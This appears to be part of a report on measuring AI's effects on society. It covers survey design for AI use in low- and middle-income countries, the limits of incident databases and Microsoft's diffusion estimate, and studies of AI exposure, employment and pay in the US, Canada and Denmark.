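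Some harms are too rare for an ordinary survey to measure well. The crime survey estimates about 71,000 robberies a year. If each had a different victim, a sample of 10,000 people would include about 14 victims. The ONS therefore prefers police records for robbery, although it trusts the survey more for theft. Counts of severe AI harms, such as deaths after a chatbot gave dangerous advice, will also have to come from records.

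### Software that sets the pace of work

Working conditions affect many more people, so sample size is less of a problem. In the Canadian Survey on Working Conditions, Statistics Canada asked workers whether software or another automated computer process had determined how fast they worked at any time in the previous year. Sixteen percent of all workers said it had, as did 24 percent of those who used AI or automation technologies.

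The wording is good because workers can answer without knowing whether the software contains AI. The two percentages still don't show that AI takes control away from workers, because Statistics Canada did not adjust them for occupation, and differences in occupation could explain the whole gap. In the invented workforce below, software sets the pace for 40 percent of people in warehouses and call centres and 10 percent of people in other jobs, whether or not they use AI.

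| Invented workforce | AI or automation users | Pace set by software | Non-users | Pace set by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and call centres | 140 | 56 | 60 | 24 |
| Other jobs | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 300 | 72 (24%) | 700 | 88 (13%) |

Overall, software sets the pace for 160 of the 1,000 workers, or 16 percent. The invented figures match the Canadian ones exactly, even though using AI has no effect on anyone in the example. Occupation could also hide a real effect. Generative AI is most common in professional jobs, and if software seldom sets the pace in those jobs, the comparison would understate AI's effect among people who do the same kind of work.

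Whether software sets the pace of work seems to depend a lot on the type of job. Software set the pace for 42 percent of people who used automated storage and retrieval systems, 40 percent of those who used machine learning and 38 percent of those who used image recognition, compared with 23 percent of those who used generative AI. Statistics Canada suggests that generative AI may play a supporting role in jobs where workers decide when to use it.

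A set pace isn't necessarily a harm, either. Some people may prefer a steady queue of tasks to a manager who interrupts them. To measure harm, a survey would also have to ask about effects, such as whether workers skipped breaks to keep up, got hurt or received a warning because of what the software recorded. Interviewing the same people before and after their employer introduced a system would give much stronger evidence than a single comparison of users with non-users.

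### Incident databases and hotline reports

Incident databases collect individual cases of harm from AI. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely mainly on news reports. They are good at showing what kinds of harm exist and how each one happened, including harms that no questionnaire yet covers. They can also record a single death that a survey would miss.

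Statisticians can't calculate a rate of harm from incident databases, because nobody knows what share of cases the databases record or how many people were at risk. A database with 300 cases of voice-cloning fraud might represent 300 victims or three million. Journalists also lose interest in a type of story once it is familiar, so the number of entries can fall while the harm grows.

Hotline figures have similar problems. NCMEC, the US national clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025, according to Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026). Researchers caution that these are not confirmed cases. The number of reports can also rise because companies search harder or label more of what they find as AI.

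The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, checks images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% increase compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. These counts don't measure the number of offenders or victims, since one offender can generate thousands of images of a single child.

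Surveys and records become more useful together if the survey asks victims whether they reported what happened, and to whom. If one victim in ten had contacted a hotline, the office could multiply the hotline's count of victims by ten to get a rough total between survey rounds. The office would need to check the multiplier in every round, because a publicity campaign for the hotline could double the number of reports without any increase in the number of victims.

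## Measuring AI use in low- and middle-income countries

Most of the surveys described so far come from rich countries. The ITU subgroup compared nine questionnaires in 2025. Only two of them, Brazil's and Colombia's, were national surveys from middle-income countries, and none was from a low-income country.

### How old the survey data are

A statistical office can only add AI questions to a survey it still runs. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) looked for countries that had reported employment by occupation since 2019 to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. These figures come mostly from labour force surveys.

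| Income group | Countries with data since 2019 | Median year of the latest data | Workers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 53 | 2024 | 634 million |
| Upper-middle | 43 | 2025 | 615 million |
| Lower-middle | 33 | 2024 | 916 million |
| Low | 17 | 2022 | 170 million |

This count is generous because it includes any country with at least one survey since 2019. At least half of the 17 low-income countries had no survey newer than 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Another 22 countries have reported occupation data to the ILO, but not since 2019.

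Money for surveys has shrunk too. In early 2025 the United States ended its support for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had collected data on child deaths, vaccination and family size in some 90 countries since 1984. Recent rounds also asked about phone and internet use, so a country that loses its next round loses one of the few surveys where a question about AI would fit. Tam (2026) writes in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* that statistical offices face cuts to their survey budgets, and tested a sampling method that reproduced national figures from the Australian census with 90 percent fewer people. This was a single case study, and Tam could check the results against a recent census, which many poor countries don't have.

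### Brazil

Cetic.br, a research centre attached to Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, produces the country's household ICT survey, TIC Domicílios. The 2025 round added three questions on generative AI. According to Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Domicílios 2025*, they follow the ones Eurostat introduced that year, so that Brazil can compare its results with those of EU countries.

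Between March and September 2025, 319 interviewers with tablets visited homes in 720 municipalities, trying each home up to four times if nobody answered. They completed interviews in 27,177 homes, about two thirds of those selected. Of these, 24,535 were for the ICT survey and the rest were for a survey of children. Violence kept interviewers away from 716 homes, and doormen or others refused them entry to 1,733. The response rate was 85 percent in the small state of Sergipe and 46 percent in Rio de Janeiro. People behind a doorman probably use AI more than average and people in violent areas probably use it less, so missing these two groups probably biases the national figure in opposite directions.

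*50 million Brazilians already use AI* (Cetic.br, 2025) reports that 32 percent of Brazilian internet users aged 10 and over, about 50 million people, used generative AI. Since 85 percent of Brazilians that age were online, about 27 percent of the whole age group used it.

The share of the population is safer to quote, because Brazil has three counts of its internet users. When asked directly, 157 million people said they used the internet. The figure rises to 163 million in Cetic.br (2025) when it includes people who said no but use phone apps that need a connection. TeleSíntese's *Uso da internet supera 90% da população pela primeira vez* (2026) reports 168.7 million, from a separate survey by the national statistics office. Cetic.br's AI questions were in the section on internet use, so the six million people who are online without knowing it were probably not asked them. Some of them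 may use the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp.

These answers are now more than a year old. *IA faz parte da rotina de mais da metade dos brasileiros* (Santiago, 2026) reported on a survey in which AI was part of the daily routine of more than half of Brazilians. Some of the increase is surely real, given how fast use grew in Europe, but Cetic.br didn't ask whether AI was part of people's routine.

Cetic.br also ran a smaller privacy survey of 2,500 internet users aged 16 and over. Bahia Notícias' *Mais da metade dos brasileiros usa IA para suporte emocional* reports that more than half of the respondents who used AI had used it for emotional support, compared with 31 percent of weekly chatbot users in the UK panel described earlier. These results are reason enough to ask about personal use in surveys outside rich countries, though the two surveys may have worded their questions differently.

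### Colombia

Colombia's statistical office, DANE, asked people whether they had used AI tools over the internet in the last 12 months. Its *Encuesta de Tecnologías de la Información y las Comunicaciones en Hogares* (2025) puts the 2024 rate at 18.0 percent of people aged 5 and over (19.7 percent for men and 16.5 percent for women). Including young children lowers the figure. According to MinTIC, the ministry for information technology, the rate was 30.6 percent among adolescents and 17.5 percent among adults.

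| Colombia, 2024, people aged 5 and over | Towns | Rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| Used the internet | 84.6% | 61.7% |
| Used AI tools | 20.4% | 8.1% |
| Used AI tools, as a share of internet users | 24% | 13% |

Better internet connections alone would not close the gap in AI use between urban and rural areas. If rural people went online as much as urban people, and rural internet users kept using AI at their current rate, rural AI use would rise from 8 to about 11 percent, closing only a quarter of the gap. The regional figures that DANE (2025) presented to the ITU's expert group are similarly puzzling. Huila had the lowest rate of AI use of any department, although 71 percent of its homes had an internet connection. Sucre had one of the eight highest rates, although only 46 percent of its homes were connected. Either connections matter less than expected, or the samples are too small to rank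 departments.

A private survey of just over 400 people by the technology centre CINTEL found that 48 percent of Colombian internet users used AI (The Standard CIO, 2025), compared with an official rate of about 23 percent. A random sample of 400 has a margin of error of about five points, so chance can't explain the 25-point gap. CINTEL ran its survey a year later, but how it recruited respondents probably matters more.

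The official survey has run only for 2020, 2021 and 2024, each time under a new agreement between DANE and the ministry. It missed 2022 and 2023, when chatbots first became popular. DANE's general survey of living conditions has included a few basic ICT questions since 2012. Adding one AI question to that survey would give Colombia a series that doesn't depend on new agreements.

### India and the UNDP survey

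India missed a good opportunity to measure AI use in early 2025. Between January and March, its National Sample Survey collected data on phones and internet use from 34,950 households with 142,065 members, according to PARI's *Comprehensive Modular Survey*. This was the first of a new type of short, single-subject survey (Factly, 2025). None of the 40 variables that NSS (2025) lists for each person is about AI, although they include whether the person can copy and paste or make a presentation. With a sample that size, one yes-or-no question would have given a national rate to within half a percentage point, even with a design effect of 5.

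This format would suit other countries that can't afford a long ICT survey. One weakness would be proxy answers, if one person answered for everyone in a typical household of four.

For its 2025 Human Development Report, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) asked people in several countries the same questions about AI. The survey covered how often they had used AI, how they had interacted with it in the past 30 days, and what they expected from it, for example whether it would help them find kinds of work that don't exist yet. The identical wording makes countries easier to compare than they are with separate national surveys. However, the question on use doesn't mention assistants inside messaging apps, which probably lowers the reported rate of use most where people do everything on a phone. A single round of the survey also can't show a trend.

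### What changes in the field

Many people in poorer countries use a phone that belongs to someone else. The Indian survey handles this well by asking separately whether people used a phone in the last three months and whether they own one. An AI question should say "on your own phone or anybody else's". Some people also get answers from AI through a relative. For example, a farmer's daughter might ask a chatbot about a diseased crop and pass on the advice. This doesn't meet the usual definition of use, but the farmer may act on the answer, so the office should ask about it separately and keep it out of the headline rate.

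Respondents who don't know the term "artificial intelligence" may still talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp every day. ITU subgroup members warned that technical terms confuse people, especially in surveys conducted in many languages or among people with low literacy. A literal translation may mean nothing to respondents, and a statistician in the capital won't necessarily notice. Product names also help. Respondents mentioned ChatGPT most in Cetic.br's *Painel TIC* (2025), an online survey of Brazilian internet users, but each country's statistical office has to find out which names are familiar there. Showing a picture of the app's icon helps people who can't read.

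People who cannot read well also cannot use the usual method for sensitive questions, which is to read them on a screen and answer in private. They can instead listen to recorded questions through headphones and tap a coloured button to answer. This privacy is even more important for questions on sexual deepfakes or emotional support from AI when relatives sit in on the interview.

Questions about AI at work usually refer to a "main job" and an employer. Someone who sells food from home, farms a plot and does occasional building work may not report using AI for a job, even if a chatbot wrote their food advertisement. Asking whether people use AI "to earn money, including farming and selling" would cover more of what they do.

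Wrong survey answers can lower the measured rate of AI use where use is common and raise it where use is rare. If 15 percent of users deny using AI and 3 percent of non-users claim to use it, as in the earlier example, a true rate of 60 percent would be measured as 52 percent, and a true rate of 5 percent as 7 percent. A richer country with 12 times the rate of a poorer one would therefore appear to have only about 7 times its rate.

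### Microsoft's estimate from computer data

Where no survey exists, governments and journalists often turn to company data. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) used records from Windows computers to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI in 147 economies.

1. **Count AI users among Windows users.** Microsoft's researchers take people who share diagnostic data and use their computer for at least 90 minutes a month, and work out what share of them visit any of 19 AI services. Suppose the answer is 20 percent.
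2. **Adjust for people who don't share data.** If a smaller share of users than the world average sends data, the researchers blend the country's figure with the global one. At half the average, each counts for half. In the invented country sharing is common, so the figure stays at 20 percent.
3. **Allow for people without a computer.** The country has 1.2 million active Windows devices, and Windows has 80 percent of the market, which implies 1.5 million computers and tablets, or 0.10 per person. The researchers then rescale this ratio so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two have 0.01 and 0.91 devices per person, the invented country gets 0.19. Multiplying by 20 percent gives 3.8 percent of people using AI on a computer.
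4. **Add phones.** If phones generate three times as much web traffic as computers, the researchers assume three times as many people use AI on them, or 11.4 percent. (They replace unusually high ratios with the regional average.)
5. **Remove double counting.** Treating phone and computer use as independent, 3.8 percent of 11.4 percent, or 0.4 percent of people, use both. The final estimate is 14.8 percent.

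The third step almost doubles the estimate, which would be 7.9 percent with the actual 0.10 devices per person. The rescaling keeps estimates for the poorest countries from falling close to zero, but it adds users whom nobody has observed.

In the example, phones account for three quarters of the estimated use, but Microsoft has no data on phones. The calculation depends on phone users behaving like the few people with computers, who are probably richer and better educated. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are hard to check.

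Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimate, and the rest are assigned a regional value. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Burkina Faso, for example, all get 8.71 percent. The published table reports this value divided by the share of each country's population that is online. This gives 13 percent of internet users in Ghana and 48 percent in Burkina Faso, only because fewer people in Burkina Faso are online. By the same calculation, 55 percent of internet users in Burundi use AI, compared with 46 percent in Norway.

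Official surveys allow a check in some countries.

| Country | Microsoft, to June 2025 | Official survey | Whom the survey covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 26.7% | 48.4% (2025) | Aged 16–74 |
| Italy | 25.8% | 19.9% (2025) | Aged 16–74 |
| Romania | 15.3% | 17.8% (2025) | Aged 16–74 |
| Brazil | 15.6% | About 27% (2025) | Aged 10 and over |
| Colombia | 20.4% | 18.0% (2024) | Aged 5 and over |

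Microsoft's estimates show about the same rate of AI use in Denmark and Italy, while Eurostat's rate for Denmark is more than twice Italy's. They also put Colombia ahead of Brazil, whereas official surveys show the reverse, though the Colombian survey is a year older. Blending may explain part of Denmark's low figure, since most users in parts of Europe refuse to share data. If the metric is this inaccurate in countries with plenty of computers, its figures for countries with few deserve even less trust. The error in Microsoft's 14.2 percent estimate for India is unknown because the telecom survey had no question about AI use.

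Misra and colleagues conclude that lack of access is the main obstacle in poor countries, because AI users made up 23 percent of people online in the 15 countries with the lowest internet use, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. That comparison is weak because the rescaling raises estimates most where computers are scarce, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any overestimate. In Colombia's survey, lack of access explained only a small part of the rural gap.

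The metric is much better at showing sudden changes. It recorded a rise in China from 8 to 20 percent within months of the chatbot DeepSeek's release in January 2025, without any interviews.

### Estimates from occupations

Another substitute estimates exposure to AI from the jobs people have. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had language models rate how much of each of 18,796 work tasks an AI agent could do. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, matched US occupations to the international classification, and weighted the averages by the number of people each country reports in each occupational group. Their scores correlate closely with the usual measures of occupational exposure, at 0.93 for one of them.

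The occupation scores were 17 percent for skilled farm workers, 12 percent for labourers and others in elementary jobs, 40 percent for service and sales workers, 70 percent for professionals and 78 percent for clerks. A country with 60 percent of its workers in farming, 15 percent each in elementary jobs and services, and 5 percent each in professional and clerical jobs would score about 26 percent. Low-income countries averaged 22.5 percent and high-income countries 48.7 percent.

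These numbers measure what AI could do, so a country where nobody used it would get the same score. They also rely on descriptions of American jobs, so a farm worker in Malawi gets the same rating as one in Iowa, although the first may use a hoe and the second a satellite-guided tractor. Most countries report only broad groups of occupations, so for all low- and middle-income countries the study used the mix of jobs within each group from Colombia's household survey. Weighting the jobs equally instead barely changed the world average, which suggests that the Colombian job mix had little effect on that average, but this doesn't test whether the American task descriptions fit other countries. The choice of model mattered more. The world average was 35 percent with one model's ratings and 51 percent with the other's.

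Old employment data cause only a small error here. If a tenth of the invented country's workers had moved from farms to shops since the last survey, its score would rise by about two points. Having no survey is a bigger problem, because the country then has no occupation data to put into the formula.

### A sequence for an office with little money

A statistical office with little money should add AI questions to an existing survey rather than start a new one. Brazil's survey required 319 interviewers and six months of fieldwork, but its three AI questions took up only a small part of an interview that averaged 34 minutes in tests. The following questions could go into any face-to-face household survey.

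| Topic | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | In the last three months, on your own phone or anybody else's, have you typed or spoken to a tool that answers your questions or writes for you, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI in WhatsApp? | Yes; no |
| Use through others | In the last three months, has anybody else used such a tool to find something out or write something for you? | Yes; no; don't know |
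| Purpose | What was it for? | School; earning money, including farming and selling; health; something else |

Interviewers should put the first two questions to everyone, including people who say they don't use the internet. The wording leaves out image generators, but adding image tools and workplace agents raised the UK rate by only three percentage points.

The office should first try the questions on 20 or 30 people, including some who can't read and speakers of each main language. Brazil held all ten of its test interviews in the state of São Paulo, which is too narrow for a country that size. Neighbouring countries can share this work, since a Swahili or Hausa version tested in one country will need only small changes in another. The ITU subgroup has suggested a public repository of national experience, and tested translations would be among the most useful material for it.

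Interviewers can also ask for a phone number and permission to call back. If 5,000 people answer in person, 8 percent use AI and the design effect is 2, the margin of error is about one point. Calling 1,000 of them six months later gives a margin of about 2.4 points, small enough to detect a doubling in use but not a rise of a point or two. The calls miss people without phones, but the office knows from the first interview how many of them used AI at that time.

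Countries in a region can pool their survey results to study small groups. If four countries each interview 900 rural women and 4 percent of them use AI, each country has 36 users, too few to describe. Together they have 144, enough for a rough picture of what these women use AI for. The statistical offices have to ask the same questions in the same period, and they should publish the result as a regional figure, not as an estimate for each country.

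### Should the time go to poverty and health?

Questions about AI take interview time away from other topics, and people who are tired after a long interview answer the last questions badly. The end of US funding for the Demographic and Health Surveys strengthens this objection to adding AI questions. A country that doesn't know how many of its children die before the age of five needs that figure more urgently than the number of chatbot users. If only a few percent of people use AI, a more precise figure would probably not change any decision.

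A government without its own figure for AI use will rely on somebody else's, and may base its spending on it. If it believed Microsoft's finding that access is the main obstacle, it might pay only for rural masts when people also need training or tools in their own language. A health ministry could also use short survey questions about whether and why people use AI to estimate how many get medical advice from a chatbot, which is itself a health statistic.

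The objection holds for new surveys and long modules, which poor countries should not fund with money meant for health or poverty data. It is weaker against adding one minute of questions every two or three years to a survey that already asks about phones. Where hardly anyone is online, the question on respondents' own use of AI is enough. A technology ministry or outside donor could pay for the questions, as Colombia's ministry did for the ICT survey, but the statistical office should put at least the first question in a survey that will continue when that money stops.

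## Linking AI use to employment and pay

Governments want statistics on AI mostly to find out whether it is causing people to lose their jobs. Figures on use and reliance can't show this. A statistical office can ask people and firms how AI has affected jobs, compare occupations that AI could affect with those it could not, or link survey answers on AI use to records of employment and pay. Linking gives the strongest evidence, but few countries can do it yet.

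### Asking workers and firms

A dismissed worker may have heard only that the company was restructuring. Other people lose out but have no dismissal to report. If a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires seven, three people work elsewhere or keep looking, and none of them knows why. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects on the US labour market may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

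Firms' answers about how AI affects employment are hard to interpret. In the US Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), more than 95 percent of firms said that AI had not changed their number of employees, according to Goldschlag, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Yet *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that employment declines were associated with using AI in more business functions. Managers may not attribute these declines to AI, or firms that are shrinking for other reasons may adopt AI more widely.

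In June 2026 the ONS asked UK businesses how AI had affected their headcount. Among those using AI to improve their operations, 63 percent reported no change, 6 percent a decrease and 1 percent an increase. The other 30 percent were presumably unsure or thought the question did not apply.

The share of AI-using firms that report cutting jobs because of AI can also stay flat while such cuts become more common across all firms. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette 2026), a Statistics Canada study, reports that this share was about 6 percent in both 2023–24 and 2024–25. Because the share of firms using AI doubled from 6 to 12 percent between those periods, the share of all firms reporting such cuts rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

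Goldschlag expects these answers to get worse as AI spreads. A firm that bought its first AI system last month can probably say whether it let anyone go as a result. Three years later, it will have retrained staff, replaced other software and changed some of its products, and nobody there will be able to isolate AI's effect. He cites a survey of executives in which about 90 percent saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40 percent expected none over the next three. Firms may therefore start to report large effects just as their reports become less reliable.

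### Comparing occupations by exposure

Researchers can avoid asking about causes by giving each occupation an exposure score, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or assist with. They attach the scores to a labour force survey or payroll file that records people's occupations, even one with no questions on AI, then check whether employment has grown more slowly in the more exposed occupations.

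Mehdi and Frenette used scores built from experts' ratings of how well AI can match human abilities such as writing, reasoning and memorising. O*NET, a US database of occupations, shows how much each job depends on those abilities. A separate complementarity score is higher for jobs that involve face-to-face contact or responsibility for other people's safety, because AI is more likely to help workers in those jobs than to replace them. The United States also has an official set of categories, published in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

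The best-known use of the method is *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers. The table sets employment of workers aged 22 to 25 at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

| Workers aged 22–25 | More exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
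|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 100 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, it would also stand at 110. It stands at 89, which is 19 percent lower, and this is the gap the economists report. Employment in the exposed occupations fell by only 11 percent. The rest of the gap comes from growth in other jobs.

The gap in youth employment between more and less exposed occupations can widen even if no jobs are lost overall, because young people who can't get one kind of job often take another. Suppose each group of occupations started with 100,000 young workers, and 10,000 of them went into less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. The groups would then have 90,000 and 110,000 workers, a gap of 18 percent, but the total number of young people with jobs would be the same.

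### What the American studies found

Studies of the whole US workforce have mostly found little effect of AI on employment. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab examined the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and, writing for Brookings, described the labour market as broadly stable. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, the Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment. However, the mix of occupations can miss changes within an occupation. If firms replaced young programmers with older ones, for example, the number of programmers would stay the same.

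Two studies from 2025 combined AI exposure scores with data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), with different results. Goldschlag and Eckhardt found little difference in employment between more and less exposed workers. Dominski and Lee found that exposure was associated with lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Since both studies used the same survey, the difference must come from choices such as the scores, the period or the comparison group.

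The evidence of a decline is stronger for young workers. The ADP study's new estimate is a 19 percent relative decline in employment, up from 15 percent on the same measure a year earlier, in the data for July 2025. Many articles still quote 16 percent from the study's 2025 version, but that figure is not comparable because it adjusts for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and little change in base pay.

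ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers, but government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that cover most US employees. The records include workers' industries but not their occupations, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce had shrunk. For example, hiring 8.8 people for every 88 employees is the same rate as hiring 10 for every 100.

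Unemployment can stay flat while young workers' employment falls. In January 2026, economists at the Dallas Fed checked the ADP result against the CPS. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* reports that the decline came mainly from fewer people, such as students, moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, and not from layoffs. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

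Graduates may still be worse off. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Someone with a computing degree who works in a shop counts as employed in the CPS. A statistical office that publishes only unemployment by exposure would miss this, so it should also publish young people's hiring and earnings.

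None of these results proves that AI caused the decline. Goldschlag cites two studies, one using job postings and the other using career profiles and unemployment claims, that found exposed jobs were already declining before November 2022. A third study found that working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did. Tucker found that some shifts began at the start of the pandemic, and estimated that changes in interest rate policy might explain up to about 3 of the 12 points, or a quarter of the decline.

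Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for remote work. They also say that exposed young workers were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position in November 2022, so the later fall isn't just the end of a hiring boom. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Young Americans have clearly lost ground in exposed jobs, but how much of that is due to AI remains an open question.

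### The same method in Canada

Mehdi and Frenette applied exposure scores to Canada's monthly Labour Force Survey, which provides official data to compare with the US results. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity grew by about 10 percent for men and 5 percent for women. Neither rate differed significantly from growth in other jobs.

Employment lagged further behind population growth among young Canadians than among older ones, but not because of exposure to AI. Among people aged 15 to 29, employment grew by about 5 percent and the population by 9 percent. Among those aged 30 to 49, employment grew by 10 percent and the population by 11 percent. Within each age group, employment growth did not differ significantly between more and less exposed jobs.

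These broad groups may hide a smaller effect. The study divides occupations at the median score, so software engineers share a group with retail salespeople and data entry clerks. Mehdi and Frenette also looked at coding jobs separately. These grew as fast as other employment, but almost all the growth was among people aged 30 to 49, and the number of coders under 30 stagnated. That resembles the US pattern, although high immigration and the trade dispute with the United States also affected the Canadian figures.

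In Canada as elsewhere, exposure scores measure only what work AI could do. Two accountants get the same score even if one uses a chatbot all day and the other has never used one.

### Denmark's linked survey

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Statistics Denmark to compare users with non-users. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks, journalists and teachers. For each occupation, they drew workplaces at random and invited everyone there who worked in that occupation, so that they could study workplaces as well as individuals.

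Statistics Denmark sent the survey invitations to people's official digital mailboxes. The two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, each went to 115,000 workers and brought about 25,000 complete responses, a response rate of about 22 percent. The 2024 respondents came from some 7,000 workplaces. The sample came from government registers, so the researchers could match every respondent to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation and did not need to ask about pay.

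In 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots. The records, which go back to 2008, show that these users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Without the earlier records, the 2024 gap would suggest that AI raises pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in users' pay with the change in non-users' pay.

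| Invented example | Before ChatGPT | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' monthly pay | 43,600 kroner | 45,780 kroner | 5% |
| Non-users' monthly pay | 40,000 kroner | 42,000 kroner | 5% |

In this example, users earn 9 percent more in both periods, so the estimated effect of AI is zero. The real estimates were also close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent by December 2024. They were no different for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Estimates for individual occupations were less precise, but none was significant.

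Users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation. The earnings of users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few users switched to raise the average. AI may have helped them get better jobs, but people who have just started a new job may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

The Danish data are also relevant to the American debate about young workers. Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development and customer support. But the early-career share of jobs changed by about the same amount at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that did not. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so even the largest extra fall the data allow at those workplaces would account for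 0.14 percentage points of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

This is good evidence that adopting chatbots did not reduce young people's jobs at the firms concerned in the first two years. It is weaker evidence about the whole economy, because the method only detects differences between users and non-users. If AI lowered the pay of all accountants by 5 percent, the estimate would be zero. Economists call an effect shared by both groups the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think it is small. For example, the 11 occupations' share of the country's total hours and earnings held steady at 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

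The comparison could also miss hiring freezes. A bank might stop recruiting juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, even if its staff don't use AI yet. The records end in December 2024, while most of the evidence for a growing American gap is more recent. Repeating the linkage with 2026 records would be more useful than almost any new survey question.

Other countries with population registers could copy this design. Norway already takes income and education from registers for its ICT survey, so it could follow respondents' pay for years afterwards without contacting them again.

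### Linking American records

The United States has no population register, but nearly all employers file quarterly wage records with their state's unemployment insurance agency. The Census Bureau combines these into a national file that follows workers from one employer to the next. Beech (2026) notes in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that the file does not record occupations, takes four to six months to become available and leaves out independent contractors.

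Goldschlag and the Foundation for American Innovation want to add workers' occupations to wage records. The Foundation calls the result "enhanced wage records". An occupation with 400 workers in the monthly CPS sample would have more than a million in the wage records, enough to follow its youngest workers separately. Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes. Alternatively, Goldschlag proposes that the Census Bureau take occupations from people's income tax returns, which would spare employers the work of reporting them.

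Neither proposal includes a cost estimate. The main cost would fall on firms, which would have to translate their own job titles into official codes. One firm might code a "growth lead" as a salesperson and another as a manager. The states run the system, so the federal government can't simply order the change, but Congress could require it by law, or pay states to modernise and offer them a common standard. The codes will also lag behind new kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service points out that data scientists got their own code only in 2018, and the next revision is due in 2028.

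Adding occupation to wage records would improve the exposure method but still wouldn't show who uses AI. Goldschlag therefore also proposes linking firms' answers in the BTOS and the Annual Business Survey to the employee file, which would show whether firms that use AI hire fewer young people than similar firms that don't. The BTOS's low response rate would limit the sample, and because its wording changed in November 2025, researchers can't treat "users" before and after that date as the same group.

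AI companies could supply another list of users. Under Goldschlag's plan, they would give the Census Bureau the names of their business customers, and the Bureau would match these to its own records, as it does with patent holders. But the list would miss firms whose staff use only free tools. The ONS found that free software was among the most common ways for UK firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality to adopt AI, so a comparison based on the list would count many users as non-users.

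Linking workers' own answers to wage records made the Danish study possible, but Goldschlag's eleven recommendations do not include it. If BLS adds an AI supplement to the CPS, the Census Bureau should look into linking the responses to wage records, with respondents' permission if the law requires it.

All of these links create privacy risks. The office needs names or identity numbers to match two files, even if researchers later see only files without them, as in Denmark. Answers must never reach employers or the tax authority. Detailed tables can also expose confidential information. If one law firm employs all the paralegals in a county, publishing their average pay reveals what the firm pays them, so the office would have to withhold the figure. Even with records on every worker, the office couldn't publish a figure for every occupation in every place.

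### The case against using the job openings survey

The nine US senators who asked for better data on AI and work also suggested adding questions about AI to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, in which BLS asks employers each month about vacancies, hires, resignations and layoffs. Goldschlag supports a version of this in which firms would report whether they use AI and perhaps how many hires and layoffs it had caused. No other US survey counts hires and layoffs caused by AI, and the results would come out monthly. He accepts that firms could answer the question on causes only for a few years.

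The Foundation for American Innovation opposes the senators' related request to collect the occupations and wages of people who join or leave a firm. The survey asks for a few totals, and listing workers one by one would take much more work. Some firms would stop answering, which would damage an important economic statistic. Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses respond each month, too few for reliable figures on individual occupations. Goldschlag agrees that occupation belongs in the wage records.

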